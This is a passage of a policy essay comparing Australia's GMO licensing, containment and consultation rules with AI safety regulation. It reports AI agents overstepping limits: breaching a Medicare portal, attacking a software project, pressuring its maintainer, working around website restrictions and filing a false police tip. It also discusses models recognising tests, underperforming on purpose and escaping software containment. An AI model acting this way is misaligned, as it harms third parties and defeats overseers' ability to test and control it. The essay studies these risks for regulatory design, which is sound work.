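Australia's rules address this kind of failure in several places. OGTR's *Application checklist for a new physical containment level 3 facility* (2022) calls for a double skin, or another listed safeguard, on waste pipes that staff can't inspect. The transport guidelines treat piping infected waste out of a facility as transport. Under the PC3 guidelines, an operator that doesn't own its building can't allow work there until it has written authority to maintain the building. That rule addresses the underlying problem at Pirbright, where several organisations depended on a pipe that none of them would replace.

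### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on American biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little more practical help than a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 later.

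Each level set standards for protecting the weights and for releasing the model. Anthropic also promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The important difference from Australia's system was that Anthropic wrote the levels, assigned its own models to them and decided whether it had complied.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out. The protections included filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems.

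In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a campaign whose organisers cited that decision. The promise to pause was the part of the policy closest to a laboratory rule, because it required containment to be in place before work continued. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever competition makes it a disadvantage, whereas a university can't abandon its PC3 airlock because a rival has done so.

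By November 2026 Anthropic was also varying its safeguards by customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. This works more like a licence for particular users than a containment level for an organism.

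### Stolen weights and wandering agents

AI containment must stop thieves from taking a model's weights and stop a running agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) from acting outside its assigned task. A measure that works well for one purpose may not help at all with the other.

Limits on outgoing data show the difference. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 10¹² bytes. If the secure system can send out only 10⁶ bytes a second, copying the file takes

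10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. The same connection could still carry some 250,000 words and fragments of words every second, so customers would get their answers while security staff had days to notice a theft. But an agent needs only a few thousand bytes to submit a form on somebody else's website, and the limit would not even slow it down.

The transport rules for GMOs also need changing before they can protect model weights. A stock check can reveal a stolen vial but not a copied file, because the original file stays in place. An AI inventory would therefore have to record every time someone read or moved the weights, as well as where the authorised copies were. Physical security matters too, because network controls can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

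AI developers have a partial equivalent to biological containment. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who steals the weights can often remove the refusals with a little extra training, but restoring the missing knowledge takes more work. Neither method contains an agent that does harm using ordinary skills such as writing software.

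### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

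The next month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute's researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful, so the testers evidently couldn't rely on its stated judgement as a barrier.

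Anthropic disclosed more cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

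Testing in a certified facility without a live internet connection would have prevented the British incident and those during Anthropic's evaluations. In each case the testers had allowed the connection, and under a rule like Australia's they would have needed a written exemption first. Certification would have to cover government testers as well as companies, just as the government agency CSIRO needs certificates for its laboratories.

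A test facility would not have prevented the incidents during Anthropic's internal use, because staff can't do ordinary online work in a facility cut off from the internet. Isolation would have stopped the Medicare breach if the agent had been under test, but OpenAI had put it to work on the open web. Agents at work need other controls, such as narrow permissions and human approval before they submit anything to an outside site.

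Certification could also have shortened the reporting delays. Australian facilities must tell the regulator about a suspected escape as soon as reasonably possible, although some licence holders still report problems late.

The Philadelphia case is also a reason not to set levels by a model's general ability alone. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's regular models, so a scale based on ability would have placed it near the bottom, yet it needed only a web connection to mislead the police. Levels for AI should also depend on what the testers allow a model to do, just as the Australian levels depend on the volume of a culture as well as the microbe in it.

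### A four-level scheme for testing AI

A scheme along Australian lines might look like this:

| Level | Models and tests | Physical requirements | Network requirements | Staffing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-studied models that can only produce text | Ordinary office | Ordinary connection | A named person in charge |
| 2 | Frontier models, and agents doing harmless tasks | Locked server room | Connections only to approved addresses; full logs | Trained testers; someone on call to stop the run |
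| 3 | Tests of dangerous abilities, or with safeguards off | Separate servers in a restricted room | No live internet; copies of websites instead; a cap on outgoing data | Two people approve every change; a monitor outside the test system |
| 4 | Models that might defeat level 3 controls | Separate building with its own servers and an independent power switch | No outside connection; results leave only after inspection | Vetted staff; constant observation by a second team |

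As with GMOs, the level would be a minimum, and testers would need written permission to depart from it. Running thousands of copies of an agent at once would move a test up a level, much as growing more than 25 litres of a culture requires a different facility. At levels 3 and 4, the certificate holder would have to control the servers, because a test on rented machines could divide responsibility, as happened with the drains at Pirbright. Disposal would mean erasing the test copies of the weights and any notes or programs the agent had saved.

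The top level would be expensive but practical for testing. One copy of the 500-billion-weight model above would fit on one or two large AI servers, which a single sealed room could hold. Training is much harder to isolate because it uses thousands of chips, so the scheme would control tests of a finished model better than it would control training.

The main weakness is that someone has to choose the containment level before the test. Laboratory levels depend on properties such as a microbe's hosts, spread and treatment, and biologists usually know a good deal about these before the microbe arrives. Testers discover some of a new model's abilities only by running it, so they need the test results to choose the level for the test.

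Biologists also occasionally create an organism that is more dangerous than they expected. In 2001, Ronald Jackson and colleagues in Canberra reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus while researching contraception for mice. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so the virus did not threaten the researchers. Such surprises are unusual in a laboratory, but the possibility of them is a normal reason for testing frontier models.

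One remedy is to start at a high containment level and move down as evidence accumulates, as the Asilomar scientists recommended for recombinant DNA. Another is to test the model repeatedly during training. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every time a model's effective computing power (adjusted for better methods) increased fourfold. Both remedies slow down work on harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and an ability can still appear between tests.

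Strict containment can also make test results less reliable. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so their better conduct may not carry over to real work. A sealed facility with imitation websites could give a model more clues that it is being tested. Containment for an agent also depends partly on software, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in the system that confines it, whereas a microbe can't search for flaws in an air filter. Level 4 should therefore rely more on physical disconnection from networks than on software. Testers should choose the level according to the most dangerous ability they can't yet rule out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

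## How the regulator assesses risk before granting a licence

A containment level limits how easily an organism can escape from a building. A licence decision also depends on what the organism might do if it escapes or if a doctor or farmer releases it on purpose. The Gene Technology Regulator examines this in a risk assessment and risk management plan. Under section 56 of the Act, the regulator must refuse a licence unless satisfied that the risks to people and the environment can be managed.

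### From context to conditions

The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Analysis Framework 2013* (2013) sets out the method. Assessors start with the context, which means the modification, the proposed dealings, the unmodified parent organism, the location of the work and any earlier releases. They also list the applicant's proposed precautions. At this stage they assume the precautions will work, and check that assumption later.

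Next the office writes risk scenarios. Each scenario links a source of harm (a new or altered trait) to a particular harm through a plausible chain of events. A botanist can check each step of "Pollen carries a drought-tolerance gene into a wild relative, which then crowds out native plants in a reserve", whereas "Modified plants might damage nature" is too vague to assess. The first list can be very long. In 2004, Hayes and colleagues proposed almost 200 scenarios for an imaginary weedkiller-tolerant canola, but when the office assessed two real canolas of this kind, it found only four scenarios substantive enough to need a full rating.

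Assessors rate each substantive scenario twice. Likelihood runs from highly unlikely (harm only in very rare circumstances) to highly likely (harm in most circumstances). Consequence runs from marginal (little or no extra harm) to major, which for the environment means extensive and lasting disruption to a whole ecosystem or species. A matrix then gives the level of risk:

| Consequence | If highly unlikely | If unlikely | If likely | If highly likely |
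|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low |
| Minor | Negligible | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Intermediate | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Major | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |

A negligible risk needs no action, and a low risk may need some. A moderate risk requires measures to reduce it that the regulator can show to be effective. A high risk is unacceptable unless the measures are both highly feasible and effective. The regulator then makes these measures conditions of the licence.

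The office describes risk in words rather than numbers because there is rarely enough experience with a new organism to calculate probabilities, and because numbers can make people overconfident. It accepts that words are vaguer and that two assessors may choose different words for the same risk.

This matrix never rates the risk of a major harm below moderate, however unlikely the harm is. But assessors can dismiss a catastrophe during screening, before they apply the matrix, if they decide that the chain of events leading to it isn't plausible. Much of the judgement therefore happens during screening.

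### DIR 198, a virus for treating cancer

Mosquitoes carry Getah virus, which makes horses ill and kills unborn and newborn pigs. One strain also tends to attack cancer cells, and VRT Pharmaceutics wanted to infuse a modified version into up to 12 cancer patients at a hospital in Adelaide. Two single-letter changes to the virus's genetic code helped it multiply in tumours. The company had already applied in 2021 to test a modified Getah virus, under the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *DIR 187* (2021).

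Getah virus is not known to occur in Australia. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan (consultation version) for DIR 198* (2023) covered four scenarios. Three were mainly about infecting other people, through mosquitoes, body fluids or accidents among staff, and the assessors screened these out as negligible. In the fourth, which was about animals, a mosquito would have to bite a patient with virus in the blood, the virus multiply inside the mosquito, and the mosquito then bite a susceptible animal.

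The assessors compared the amount of virus in a patient's blood with the amount a mosquito needs. The largest dose was 3 × 10⁹ infectious doses (one infectious dose is the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it). Spread through five litres of blood, or 5 × 10⁶ microlitres, this gives

(3 × 10⁹) ÷ (5 × 10⁶) = 600 infectious doses per microlitre.

Virus levels in blood samples from patients in China, scaled up to the Australian dose, suggested that a patient's blood could contain up to 27,500 copies of the viral genome per microlitre soon after the fifth daily infusion. In the company's experiment, one common mosquito species needed about 500,000 copies per microlitre to transmit the virus. But an outside expert put the level for natural transmission of such viruses at about 10,000, and in other laboratory work mosquitoes had become infected with as few as 20. Nobody had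 studied which Australian mosquitoes can carry Getah.

The draft plan also has a problem with units, because it later treats the figure of 600 as genome copies, although it records the company's statement that one infectious dose corresponded to about 750 copies in at least one experiment. At that ratio, the blood could briefly hold 450,000 copies per microlitre, close to the company's threshold.

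The likelihood rating still holds despite this, because it depended mostly on keeping mosquitoes away from patients. Patients would stay indoors for the five days of infusions and until two consecutive blood tests were negative. An infected mosquito would then have to get from a city hospital to a susceptible animal. The assessors rated this whole chain of events highly unlikely.

The regulator rated the consequence as major, despite the company's evidence that the virus had not made horses, cattle or piglets ill. The company had no data on pregnant sows, and its piglet experiment may have been unable to reveal the disease, because even a strain from a real outbreak among sows and newborn piglets caused no symptoms in it. If the virus became established among Australian animals, it would probably remain permanently. The regulator classes a major but highly unlikely harm, such as this one,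 as a moderate risk.

The draft conditions mostly aimed to stop mosquitoes from catching the virus from patients. They made the hospital stay and the negative tests compulsory. The test had to detect about three to five copies per microlitre, well below the 20 that had infected mosquitoes. Each room needed an electric insect trap, and patients leaving it had to wear long clothes and repellent. The trial had to stay in South Australia because several other possible carriers live in Queensland and the Northern Territory. The company had also offered to have patients avoid mosquitoes for a week after discharge, but the assessors left this out because patients would by then have too little virus to infect a mosquito.

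The hospital stay was both a reason for the "highly unlikely" rating and the main measure against the risk. Using it for both is legitimate, since the rating holds only if the stay is compulsory. But the assessors never rated the risk without the stay, so readers can't tell how much the rating depends on the hospital enforcing that one rule. No improvement from the extra conditions could appear in the matrix, because the likelihood already had the lowest rating.

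The regulator never tested these conditions in practice. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *DIR 198* entry lists the application as "Ceased to consider" and gives no reason. Virus trials can be licensed, though. The Office's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan for DIR 222* (2026) announced a licence for a trial of a modified adenovirus against rectal cancer.

### The parent organism as a baseline

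Every organism can do some harm, so assessors normally consider only the harm that the modification adds. Ordinary canola can be a weed, for example, so a modified canola raises concern only if it is a worse weed. In DIR 198, the assessors did not pursue the possibility of new mutations arising in tumours because the unmodified virus also mutates.

The assessors did not apply this reasoning to the mosquitoes. Almost all the harm in that scenario would come from Getah virus itself, and perhaps none from the two altered genetic letters. A strict comparison with the parent virus would therefore have found little extra risk, even though the trial could bring a new animal disease to Australia. The assessors in effect compared the trial with an Australia free of Getah. The framework leaves room for this because it includes the caveat that choosing a comparator is harder when the parent is absent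 from the country. This was the right choice because a licence permits an activity, so the regulator needs to know what changes if the activity goes ahead.

### Uncertainty

The office distinguishes uncertainty about facts, such as missing data or natural variation, from uncertainty about ideas, such as vague terms or differing perceptions of risk. Assessors can ask for more data, make cautious assumptions, consult experts or add controls.

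For DIR 198, the assessors mostly made cautious assumptions. Many Australian animals carry antibodies to Ross River virus, a close relative of Getah, which might protect them. The assessors did not count this protection because nobody had measured it. They also listed what the company might need to provide before a larger trial, including data on pregnant animals.

The framework ranks evidence by reliability, from validated studies that follow international protocols at the top to unsupported statements at the bottom. An absence of reported problems ranks just above unsupported statements. By that standard, months of use without a known disaster would be weak evidence that an AI model is safe.

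### Why benefits are left out

The regulator would have given no weight to the chance that VRT's virus would prolong the patients' lives. The Act's object is protection, and the framework excludes the benefits of gene technology from the assessment, along with effects on trade and culture. Other bodies, including the national medicines regulator and hospital ethics committees, deal with patients' safety and whether a treatment works. Paul Keese, who led the office's reviews of the framework, explains in *Building an Effective Biosafety Regulatory System* (2019) that policy plays a key role in deciding what counts as harm.

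Leaving out benefits spares the regulator from judging an applicant's sales forecasts. It also protects people who bear a risk without sharing the gain, such as pig farmers near a cancer trial. However, it leaves out what is lost when a licence is refused. Farmers growing one insect-resistant cotton used 85% less insecticide, but under the framework the regulator treats this as a change in the baseline for assessing the next application, not as a benefit of the cotton.

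Some proposals for licensing AI would have the regulator weigh benefits as well as risks. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked the US Congress for a body like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that would balance the two. The Australian rule, which excludes benefits, would be awkward to apply to a model that finds software flaws, since defenders and attackers want the same ability. An AI regulator could still leave out profit and convenience but count defensive use where it makes an attack less likely, because that is part of assessing the risk.

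### The technical advisory committee

The Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee gives the regulator scientific advice, but the regulator makes the decision. According to the record of the committee's December 2024 meeting (Office of the Gene Technology Regulator, 2025), the regulator must consult the committee twice about a commercial release, first on what the plan should consider and later on the draft. For a limited and controlled release, such as DIR 198, only the second consultation is compulsory. The regulator may also consult experts about contained work.

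For DIR 198, the regulator did more than the rule required by consulting two outside virology experts before publishing the draft. The committee then considered extra data from the company and discussed the company's claims about the modifications (Office of the Gene Technology Regulator, 2024). At the same meeting, the committee agreed that the assessors of another application had identified every plausible scenario, needed no further information and had reached a sound overall conclusion.

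The consultation rules may change. In January 2026, the Australian Department of Health's consultation paper *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* proposed new classes of licence with different consultation requirements. The department later explained that section 49 of the draft bill would let regulations set out whom the regulator must consult on a plan. The duty to consult the committee could then vary by class of licence, and a government could change it without a new Act.

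### The same steps for an invented AI model

Suppose a company applies to release Banksia, a hypothetical frontier model that can break into computer networks without human help. The context for the risk assessment would include the model and its safeguards, the tools criminals already have, and the state of the networks they might attack. In one scenario, a gang with little technical skill uses Banksia to lock hospital records for ransom, and patients die because treatment is delayed.

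| Link in the chain | Hosted access | Open weights | Evidence obtainable now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang gets the model | It needs an account, which the company can close | It downloads a copy that nobody can recall | Company records of account checks |
| The model helps the gang | Refusals and filters are in the way | The gang can often train the refusals away | Attempts by testers, limited to methods they know |
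| The model enters a hospital network | Its skill stays at the level tested, unless the company changes it | Other people's extra training may improve it | Scores on simulated networks |
| Nobody stops the attack in time | The company or the hospital may notice | Only the hospital and its suppliers may notice | Staged attacks on the company's monitoring |
| Patients are harmed | The company can block further attacks | Attacks on other hospitals can continue | Records of past hospital attacks |

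Current evaluations are most useful for the third link and help with the second. They can't show how many gangs would try or how well a typical hospital would respond. An assessor would have to rely on judgement for both, as the Australian assessors did for mosquitoes.

A reasonable assessor might rate the hosted scenario as "unlikely" and its harm as "intermediate", because the company could stop the attacks after the first few. The risk would then be moderate, and it would stay moderate if the likelihood were raised to "likely". With open weights, the same assessor might rate the scenario as "likely" and its harm as "major", which gives a high risk. This result depends more on the likelihood rating, because changing it to "unlikely" would lower the risk to moderate.

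Hosted access and open weights differ more in the conditions the regulator could impose than in their risk ratings. For hosted access, the regulator could require the company to check the identity of users doing security work, pass a test of its monitoring and cut off attackers within a set time. With open weights, no condition on the company can affect the gang once it has a copy. The regulator could delay publication until hospitals had fixed the flaws Banksia can find, or require the company to remove the dangerous ability first. If neither was enough, a rule like section 56 would require the regulator to refuse the licence.

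Criminals also make long chains of events less reassuring. In DIR 198, several improbable steps in a row made the harm highly unlikely. But a gang that fails at one hospital can try another. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

AI assessors should therefore rate the likelihood across all expected attempts, not for a single one. The Australian framework lists vandalism and terrorism among the things to consider, but an AI assessment would need to treat deliberate misuse as a normal case.

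### What to compare a model with

A frontier model has no equivalent of the parent organism with a long history of safe use. Its predecessor may be only months old, with a record that is poor or hardly studied. One possible baseline is what people can already do with existing tools. The extra harm a model makes possible beyond that is called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed this approach for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

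Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, refusing to license Banksia protects few hospitals. But the measure can fail badly over a series of decisions, because each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose amateurs can break into 10% of test networks with existing tools, and each new model adds five percentage points. A regulator might call every increase minor, but after ten models amateurs could break into 60%.

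The regulator could avoid this by making two comparisons. Comparing with the tools available now would show what a refusal could still prevent, and comparing with those available on a fixed earlier date would show how much risk a series of approvals had added. DIR 198 is a precedent for using a comparator in addition to the obvious one.

### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for schemes in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Their model is the FDA's control of new medicines. They argue that simply copying the FDA's approach would work badly for frontier AI, but they say they have not shown that approval regulation could never work.

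The first difficulty for AI regulators is defining the product. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but a model's risks can change when someone trains it further or connects it to new software. A law that licenses dealings can partly address this by approving a described activity and requiring a fresh assessment when the activity changes. This works while the developer controls the model, but it does little for open-weight models, because the people changing them may never contact the regulator.

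Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about AI's risks. Drug regulators know many of the places to look for harm, such as the liver, and can estimate how often it occurs. AI assessors may be unable to assign probabilities to harms, or even to list everything that could go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

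Australia's assessors rarely have probabilities for a new organism, but they still reach decisions by describing risk in words and making cautious assumptions. However, they can't rate a scenario that nobody has thought of. The best protection is to keep the first use small, so that a surprise does limited damage. The 12-patient limit in DIR 198 restricted the possible damage in this way.

Another objection is that AI risks may be transmissible and spread harm beyond the original product and user. GMO regulation is a better guide for such risks than ordinary drug approval, because its assessors routinely ask whether an organism will reproduce and spread. For DIR 198, they considered whether horses, pigs or native animals could pass the virus to more mosquitoes.

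Carpenter and Ezell also worry about whether companies would do the testing properly. Even in medicine, one study they cite found that five years after drugs were approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An AI regulator should be wary of granting a licence on the promise of later tests.

They reply to some of their own concerns. Training a frontier model takes so much computing that outsiders may be able to detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers manageable. Requiring approval also gives a company a reason to test more, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would demand of itself. They expect regulators to learn from other AI rules and from better testing methods.

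### System cards and safety cases

AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, known problems and safeguards. These cards can contain more technical detail than a plan like the one for DIR 198. But the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model, usually while competitors are preparing their own releases. Carpenter and Ezell describe developers' disclosures as inconsistent and incomplete, and note that some internal testing may go undocumented.

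A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. The advantage of a safety case over a system card is that the writer must explain why the test results justify the conclusion, which lets critics challenge a particular step.

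The Australian regulator also relies heavily on the applicant. VRT supplied most of the evidence on its own virus, but the regulator's staff wrote the scenarios and interpreted the results. Although VRT's animal studies suggested that the virus was harmless, the assessors rated the possible harm as major because the studies had gaps. A company assessing its own product, as AI developers do in system cards, could have reported the healthy piglets in those studies as evidence of safety.

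An AI regulator should use the same division of labour. The developer knows the model best, so it should run many of the tests and submit a safety case. The regulator should write its own scenarios before reading that case, because otherwise the developer's choice of which risks to consider is likely to shape the whole assessment. The regulator would also need enough access to the model to repeat the most important tests.

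### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a virus, an AI model may behave differently when it is being studied. Carpenter and Ezell cite the concern that training could teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. The UK AI Security Institute's replays have already raised this concern about the better conduct of newer Claude models.

Suppose half the models sent for testing would misbehave in real work, and the test catches 90% of those while passing every well-behaved model. About 9% of the models that pass would then be bad. If the bad models detect the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and about 35% of the models that pass are bad.

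A failed test is still strong evidence, since the model has shown that it can do the harmful thing. A pass is much weaker evidence, and a low score on a test of ability is also doubtful if the model could have deliberately underperformed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, and that the model would behave well even if it could cause one. The last kind of argument is weakened most if the model can recognise when it is being tested. A regulator should therefore assume that a model might do whatever it can do, and base the licence mainly on controls that work even if the model is uncooperative.

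Testers can also run the check that exposed the weakness in VRT's piglet experiment. They can train a model to misbehave secretly and give it the same test as the applicant's model. If the test does not detect the misbehaviour, the regulator should give little weight to the applicant's model passing it.

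## Public consultation and published decisions

The scientists who write a risk plan can miss a route to harm or confuse two units, as apparently happened in the draft for DIR 198. Before deciding on a release licence, Australia's Gene Technology Regulator must show the draft plan to outside experts, other governments and the public. The law does not require public comment on contained work.

### Who comments, and when

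A commercial release involves two rounds of consultation. In the first, the regulator asks the states and territories, the technical committee, several federal agencies, the environment minister and the local councils concerned what the plan should cover. In the second, they and anyone else can comment on the draft plan. A small, controlled trial has only the second round.

The regulator's office announces applications on its website and alerts newsletter subscribers (OGTR, *Public participation in assessing gene technology*, 2021). It publicises decisions on the website, in an official gazette and in newspapers. In 2025 the public had six weeks to comment on a canola field trial (OGTR, *DIR 212 Invitation to comment on a field trial*, 2025) and eight weeks to comment on the commercial release of a cotton. The cotton notice (OGTR, 2025) invited written submissions only on human health and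 the environment.

The final plan summarises the submissions and shows where it deals with the issues they raised. Anyone can read it online with the licence conditions. The public record contains much less about notifiable low risk dealings. It gives the project's title, the organisation and the kind of dealing, according to the University of New England's form *Interim notification of a notifiable low risk dealing*.

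New Zealand's 1996 law goes further in one respect. According to the Environment Guide, people have 30 working days to respond to a publicly notified application, and they can both comment in writing and ask to be heard. Canada appears to do much less. The Canadian Biotechnology Action Network, a campaign group, complains in *Are GM crops well regulated* that officials assess GMOs without public participation and publish only a short summary after each approval.

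### The ethics committee

Australia also has a Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee, which advises on ethical questions, guidelines, and how to consult communities and explain risks. The regulator is not legally required to consult it on any licence application. OGTR records that it met once in the year to June 2025, while the technical committee met seven times.

Yusoff counts 18 meetings of the ethics committee since 2008, mostly on general matters such as consent and privacy when a patient might count as a GMO. The technical committee must include one of the ethics committee's members and a layperson. The ethics committee is therefore linked to individual licences through a single seat on a panel whose job is to give scientific advice.

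### Commercial secrets

An applicant can ask the regulator to declare information confidential under section 185 of the Act. This mainly protects trade secrets and other information that would lose its commercial value if competitors saw it. For a trial of stress-tolerant canola, OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan* (2024) discloses only that the plants contain a gene from yeast. The expert committee and government agencies could learn which gene it was. Outsiders could comment on how far the pollen might travel but could not check what the gene does.

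Such requests are routine. In the year to June 2025 the office received 12 relating to release licences and 13 applications for the licences themselves, although one application may lead to several requests.

Neighbouring farmers have good reason to know where a field trial is, and the Act makes its location much harder to hide. That openness carries some risk. In 2011 Greenpeace activists destroyed a trial crop of genetically modified wheat that CSIRO was growing near Canberra.

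### Whether comments change decisions

The best-studied case is InVigor canola, Australia's first modified food crop. Bayer CropScience applied in July 2002 to sell this weedkiller-tolerant canola. The regulator, Sue Meek, published a draft plan in April 2003. During two months of consultation, her office received 256 written submissions, 531 campaign letters and emails in eight standard versions, and five petitions with 471 signatures.

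Meek issued the licence that July. SeedQuest's *Australian Gene Technology Regulator issues licence for commercial release* (2003) reprints her statement, in which she praised the public's "thoughtful feedback" and promised a review, with public input, after three years of commercial planting. The final plan explained more about weeds and herbicides and added recent research on the spread of genes to two wild relatives of canola. But OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan* (2003) says the draft had already covered every health and environmental issue people raised. Some had asked why the licence conditions did not include the industry's plans for keeping modified and ordinary canola apart, and the final licence still left those plans out.

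Ross (2007), in *Providing "Thoughtful Feedback"*, judged that public input had "proved to be minimal", and blamed the limits of any consultation about risk assessment and the very wide discretion the law gives the office. An earlier thesis, *Thoughtful feedback* (Ross, 2004), argued that the office had marginalised the public when it could have done otherwise.

These explanations call for different remedies. If risk assessment is the obstacle, only a law with wider criteria would help. If discretion is the obstacle, Parliament could require the office to answer each argument and list what it changed as a result. Small changes to a draft are also weak evidence of a bad process, because a sound draft would need few corrections.

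Later cases look similar. OGTR's *DIR 108* (2011), on another canola, reports that consultation identified no new risks. OGTR's *DIR-215 Limited and controlled release of canola* (2025) reports support for the proposed controls on a field trial, along with some requests for clarification.

Critics also point to the approval rate. Paull, an opponent of modified crops at the University of Tasmania, claimed in 2019 that the regulator had denied none of 167 applications. By June 2025 the office had issued 188 release licences and listed seven applications as not approved, a category that includes those it stopped considering. A high approval rate isn't conclusive, because applicants can withdraw weak applications and the regulator can control risks through conditions. A better measure would be how often the conditions change between the draft and the final plan. None of the 18 tables in the office's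 latest annual report includes this figure.

Yusoff gives a more hopeful account of the 2019 dispute over gene editing, but the public campaign against the new rules did not win its central demand. The Greens complained that the regulator had consulted farmers too little about organic markets, and tried to overturn the rules in the Senate, but lost the vote. Yusoff writes that the government repealed the part that deregulated certain techniques after the campaign. That is not true of SDN-1 organisms, the main ones in dispute, which the regulations still exclude.

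### Objections that cannot decide a case

Many of the InVigor submissions were about exports, organic farming, liability and the cost of keeping crops separate. The office replied that these were outside its powers, so even a sound objection about lost export sales could not affect the licence. It also could not take into account letters that opposed GMOs in general without identifying a risk to health or the environment.

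Governments had chosen this limit because they feared that economic questions would compromise the scientific assessment. The limit also makes decisions more predictable, since applicants know which kinds of evidence can lead to a refusal and can't lose a licence merely because a crop is unpopular. These are good reasons for a narrow licence as long as another body can decide the remaining questions.

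State governments could consider trade, which the federal regulator could not. New South Wales passed a law in June 2003 that let it ban the growing of particular modified food crops. NSW DPIRD's *GM canola* attributes the law to concern about market access and trade. A federal licence for InVigor canola therefore did not guarantee that farmers could plant it. When South Australia consulted on modified canola, it took submissions on market effects but not on health or the environment, so anyone worried about both had to make their case to the state and federal governments separately.

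People with ethical objections had no equivalent forum. The federal Act allowed the states to create GM or GM-free areas "for marketing purposes", which does not cover a belief that altering a species is wrong. The regulator commissions surveys of public attitudes, but the number of supporters or opponents cannot affect a licence. In the 2024 survey, 53% of people supported gene technology in food.

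### Voting on GMOs in the European Union

The European Union lets politicians vote on individual products. After the European Food Safety Authority assesses a GMO, the European Commission drafts a decision and the member states vote on it. Approval or rejection needs a qualified majority of at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Usually neither side reaches it. An appeal committee then votes, generally with the same result, and the Commission makes the decision itself, normally in favour.

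In a 2015 review, the European Commission acknowledged that it had adopted every authorisation under the EU's 2003 law on modified food without the support of a committee of member states. A procedure meant for exceptional cases had become the normal one. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed growing an insect-resistant maize and only five supported it, but the opponents lacked enough weighted votes to block it. The Commission then left the application undecided for years.

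The EU's arrangement is arguably worse than Australia's for public trust. The Commission may approve a product even after most governments have voted against it. In Australia, ministers oversee the scheme and set policy but do not vote on individual licences, and anyone who objects on economic grounds learns at the start that the regulator can't consider the point.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information and public participation, binds the EU and most European countries, but not Australia. Its members adopted an amendment in 2005 that requires them to consult the public before most releases of GMOs, take account of the comments, and publish their decisions with reasons. Governments may not keep the general description of the organism, the place of release or the environmental risk assessment secret. The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the members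 and appears to have come into force only in April 2025.

### The proposal to consult less

In January 2026 the Australian Department of Health proposed requiring public consultation on fewer licences. The regulator would have to consult the public only on licences for novel GMOs that are outside containment and are not therapeutic goods. A GMO would be novel if its parent organism was novel or gene technology had given it a novel trait. For other licences the regulator would consult the technical committee, sometimes with the states and federal agencies, or nobody.

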